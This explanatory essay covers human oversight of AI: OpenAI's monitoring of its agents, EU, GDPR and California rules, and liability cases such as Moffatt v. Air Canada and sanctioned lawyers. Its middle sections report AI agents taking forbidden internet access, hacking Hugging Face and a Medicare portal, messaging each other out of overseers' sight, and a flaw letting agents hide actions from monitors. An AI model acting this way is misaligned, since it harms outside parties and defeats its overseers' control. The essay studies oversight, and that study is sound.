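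Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. If they are right, human checking still limits what reaches users, at least partly. But the extra code may also have been less worth releasing. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in their total use.

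### What OpenAI watches in its own agents

AI companies also have to supervise agents that they are still training and testing, often before anyone outside knows the models exist. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's arrangements as of August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written down and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

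OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Each kind of evidence has gaps. A log records what an agent did, but each step of a harmful plan may look ordinary on its own. Written reasoning can reveal the plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the agent writes down what drives its actions. The developers interviewed in 2025 had found agents' explanations unreliable. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so a monitor that works on one model may do worse on the next.

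Some of an agent's actions may also never reach the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

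People still take part in much of this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those interventions show that people were helping the agents, but not that anyone was looking for misconduct.

### How long two incidents went unnoticed

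In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they got online and broke into systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

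| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the internal system fails |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages again after OpenAI rebuilds the system |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
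| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual use of credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the break-in. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the public by the fifth day. An alert from ordinary security monitoring of credentials led OpenAI to its agents.

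The agents' written reasoning contained a clear warning in this case, but nobody acted on it in time. One agent considered whether using Hugging Face's systems was within its task and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI had run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it has since extended monitoring to more tool use, including in such tests.

After the incident, OpenAI ran improved monitors over old records of the agents' reasoning and found that unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught the behaviour before the incident.

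One team had also seen part of the problem in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert, when it noticed the messages. That team had the right information, but the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. A firm rule about whom to tell might have solved that, but better monitors wouldn't have.

During the incident, 93% of the test tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. This suggests that a laboratory that can't watch every agent closely could concentrate on agents stuck on such tasks, much as the Swedish hospitals gave the riskiest mammograms a second reader.

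The second incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By August the company was reviewing its models' past activity because of the Hugging Face break-in. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

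OpenAI's 30-minute targets apply only after something has raised a concern. They could have shortened the response in late May if the team's observation had counted as a concern. They wouldn't have shortened the eight days between the break-in and the alert, or the weeks before OpenAI learned about Medicare, because no alert had yet triggered the targets.

### Two pauses in training

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, and some of the work later resumed under tighter controls. In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

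In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reports give different dates for the incident, so it is unclear how quickly the company reacted. NDTV dates it to 2 September, which would mean a delay of more than two weeks, but other reports date it to 20 September, about when the pause began.

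During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder one may exist. OpenAI also blocked internet access while training its most advanced models. If that block holds, an agent in training can't break into another company's systems, even if every monitor misses the attempt.

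## Who must check by law, and who answers for errors

OpenAI decided for itself how closely to watch its agents during training, and most companies that use AI can do the same. They have less freedom when a system affects someone's loan, job or medical treatment. Some laws require a person to oversee the system or take part in its decisions. Others let the company choose, but hold it liable if something goes wrong.

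### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out a detailed rule on human oversight for the systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to The National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products such as medical devices and machinery can also be classed as high-risk.

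The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. The first requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. The third requires the amount of oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It allows the developer to build the measures into the system, or to identify measures for the organisation that uses it to put in place.

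The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a bank.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | For a loan officer, this might mean |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that it does badly with self-employed applicants |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a precise-looking score can be wrong |
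| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 70 isn't a 70% chance of repayment |
| (d) | Ignore, override or reverse an output | Granting a loan that the system would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting all automatic refusals after a faulty update |

This list does not require a person to approve every output. The overseer must be able to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so live supervision could be enough for some systems. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per case.

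This makes it hard to tell whether a bank has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice between checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which show more but take more resources. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the loan officer has an override button and took a course on automation bias. But in the flight-simulator experiments, training about automation bias didn't reduce how often people missed problems that the computer hadn't flagged. Planting known errors would be a better test of clause (b) than asking officers whether they are aware of the bias.

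The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's own explanation, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed a match may simply agree. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can do some of the worst harm.

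None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the transitional rules, under which a system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit system without meeting Article 14, provided it didn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities have their own deadline.

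### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 14 sets rules for how developers design certain systems. People in the EU already have a related right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The article gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own example is the refusal of an online credit application.

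The exceptions are broad. A company may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who doesn't complain may therefore never have a human look at their case.

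When companies say a decision wasn't "solely" automated, European courts have looked at what the person actually contributed, so having an employee click "confirm" may not be enough. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found Uber hadn't shown that their part was much more than symbolic.

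Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA scored a woman's likelihood of repaying, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company that produces a score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when another company's employee signs the refusal.

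It is hard to tell when a reviewer relies too heavily on a machine's output. A high approval rate, like that of Claude Code's users, isn't enough to show this. A court would also need to know how long the reviewers took, what they looked at and whether they ever had good reason to refuse.

### California and Utah

The United States has no general federal counterpart to either article, and the states have taken different approaches. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from 1 July 2027 an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the output, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate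 the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice with a contact for more information, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

This is more demanding than a confirmation click because the reviewer has to look at evidence, but the evidence may have the same fault as the output. Suppose a system recommends firing a warehouse worker for long periods of inactivity, and the worker was on medical leave that nobody had recorded. The activity log will support the recommendation, so a manager who checks only the log will miss the mistake. Talking to the worker would probably reveal it, but the law allows either method.

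CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, enforced by the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. An earlier version of the bill would also have let workers sue for damages. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors too.

California also passed a medical AI law, AB 1979, which prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. By contrast, HealthDay reports that Utah, as part of its pilots, set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber so that Nolla's system could prescribe acne creams.

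Utah's waiver removes the requirement that a person make the decision, but courts still settle who pays for a bad one. Holland & Knight explain that the state has only agreed not to enforce particular rules against the company and certain clinicians who work with it, and only for the service in the agreement. Federal law still applies. The agreement does not protect the company or the clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care, so an injured patient can still sue.

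### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's error. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, posted on another page of the website, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

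Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

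A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is simple. Air Canada was just as responsible for the chatbot's answer even though nobody at the airline had read it before Moffatt did. The airline had chosen the chatbot and could have corrected it, and Moffatt had no way to know that the answer was wrong.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts treat a lawyer who uses a chatbot differently from a customer who uses one, because the lawyer has a professional duty to check its output. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

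Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The true number of filings with invented material must be higher, because some judges and opponents won't have noticed it.

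Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better AI tools for most of the decline. A separate Canadian count is still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. About 83% of the Canadian cases involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose, and 77% of the cases reviewed ended with a warning or no recorded sanction.

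Lawyers can face much worse. On 13 November 2026 the president of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone there for two years. According to the court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), she had cited cases that didn't exist, made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The judges held that she should have "independently and carefully checked" every AI-generated reference and argument against an authoritative source, such as the court's free database. A quick search would have exposed many of the errors.

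The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that the judges counted the hours the court spent checking the lawyer's work as harm to the administration of justice.

A lawyer can't satisfy the duty to check by having a second AI system do it. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist. After he filed further false citations, the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 and entered judgment against his client without a trial.

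### Blame without control

A lawyer who signs a brief can look up every case in it, but many people who answer for AI systems have much less control. Elish, an anthropologist, developed her idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but she argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers while the operator takes the blame.

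A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against driver complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had asked her to watch for hours for something that almost never happens, which people are known to do badly.

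Courts don't always punish whoever's name is on the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented cases. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

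Each of Nolla's acne prescriptions carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. According to Holland & Knight, the record also marks the prescription as AI-initiated and includes the overseeing prescriber's identification number. While physicians review every prescription before it goes out, the name indicates, as it usually does, that a clinician has seen the prescription. It can no longer indicate that once they review only a monthly sample. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten prescriptions would carry the name of a clinician who had probably never seen them.

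The name may serve mainly as a contact for pharmacists and regulators, which would be harmless and useful. But the agreement doesn't protect clinicians from lawsuits, so a patient who has a bad reaction could sue the one named on the prescription. It's uncertain whether a court would hold that clinician liable for a prescription they never read. The clinician has some control, because patients can message a physician and the system refers some cases before prescribing. For an ordinary prescription outside the sample, though, the clinician has neither the information nor the chance to refuse that an overseer needs. On those prescriptions, the clinician is in the position that Elish describes unless Nolla agrees to take the blame.

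### Whether a name makes people careful

Supporters of named responsibility can reply that someone who will answer for an error has a reason to look for it. The strength of that reason depends on the cost of checking and the likely penalty. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs five minutes to look up each of 60 cases, checking the brief costs $1,500. With a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs only $500 on average. With the same chance of paying $38,877.59, skipping it costs about $3,900 on average, so checking is worthwhile even without counting the lawyer's reputation.

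The evidence that this works is mixed. The number of cases in Charlotin's database kept growing for years after *Mata* made the news, and he attributes the recent decline to technology, not fear. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer's own office warned him when a clerk caught invented quotations in his draft, and that he then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. In the flight-simulator study of professional pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more.

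The incentive can't make Nolla's clinicians read every prescription, because doing so would remove most of the savings. But it could influence the terms they accept before they start. A clinician who knows that their name will appear on thousands of unread prescriptions can refuse to take part without a larger sample of prescriptions to check, the power to halt the system and a promise that the company will cover any claims. This protects patients only if clinicians can realistically refuse. A clinician's name adds little protection if Nolla can easily find someone else to sign.

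### Responsibility without observation

Air Canada was responsible for a statement that none of its employees had seen, so a company can be responsible for output that nobody observed. The question is whether making companies pay for errors could replace having a person check. The EU is moving partly in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

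Liability has the advantage of falling on a company that can fix the system. The company can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may be better testing or a shorter drug list instead of a tired reviewer. But liability works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the system and think a claim is worth the trouble. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, costing each $650, and only 20 claim. The company pays $13,000 for $650,000 of harm and has little reason to spend more than that on a fix. A company may also try to limit what it owes, as Doctronic did with the $200 cap that Utah's officials objected to.

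Insurance makes it more likely that money is available when a claim succeeds. An insurer could also demand tests and charge more for a riskier system. But an insurer, like a regulator, has trouble estimating how often rare errors occur from a short record. It also can't assume that claims will be independent, because one faulty update could injure patients across the country in the same week.

An audit can find errors that victims never notice, such as when a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified applicants. But auditors have to examine records or a sample of outputs, so an audit replaces the person who watches each case with one who reviews the work later and less often.

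For acne cream or an airline refund, that combination could reasonably replace approval of each output, since most of the harm is small or money can repair it. It is a poor substitute where the harm is permanent. A later payment can't help a patient who has died of internal bleeding, and the prospect of paying the family a large award could prevent the death only by making the company more careful beforehand.

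Compensation also doesn't provide everything that Article 22 and the California law are meant to protect. A worker whom a system wrongly marked as idle during medical leave may want to explain the leave to someone who can change the decision. Money paid a year later doesn't give them that chance, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a manager would.
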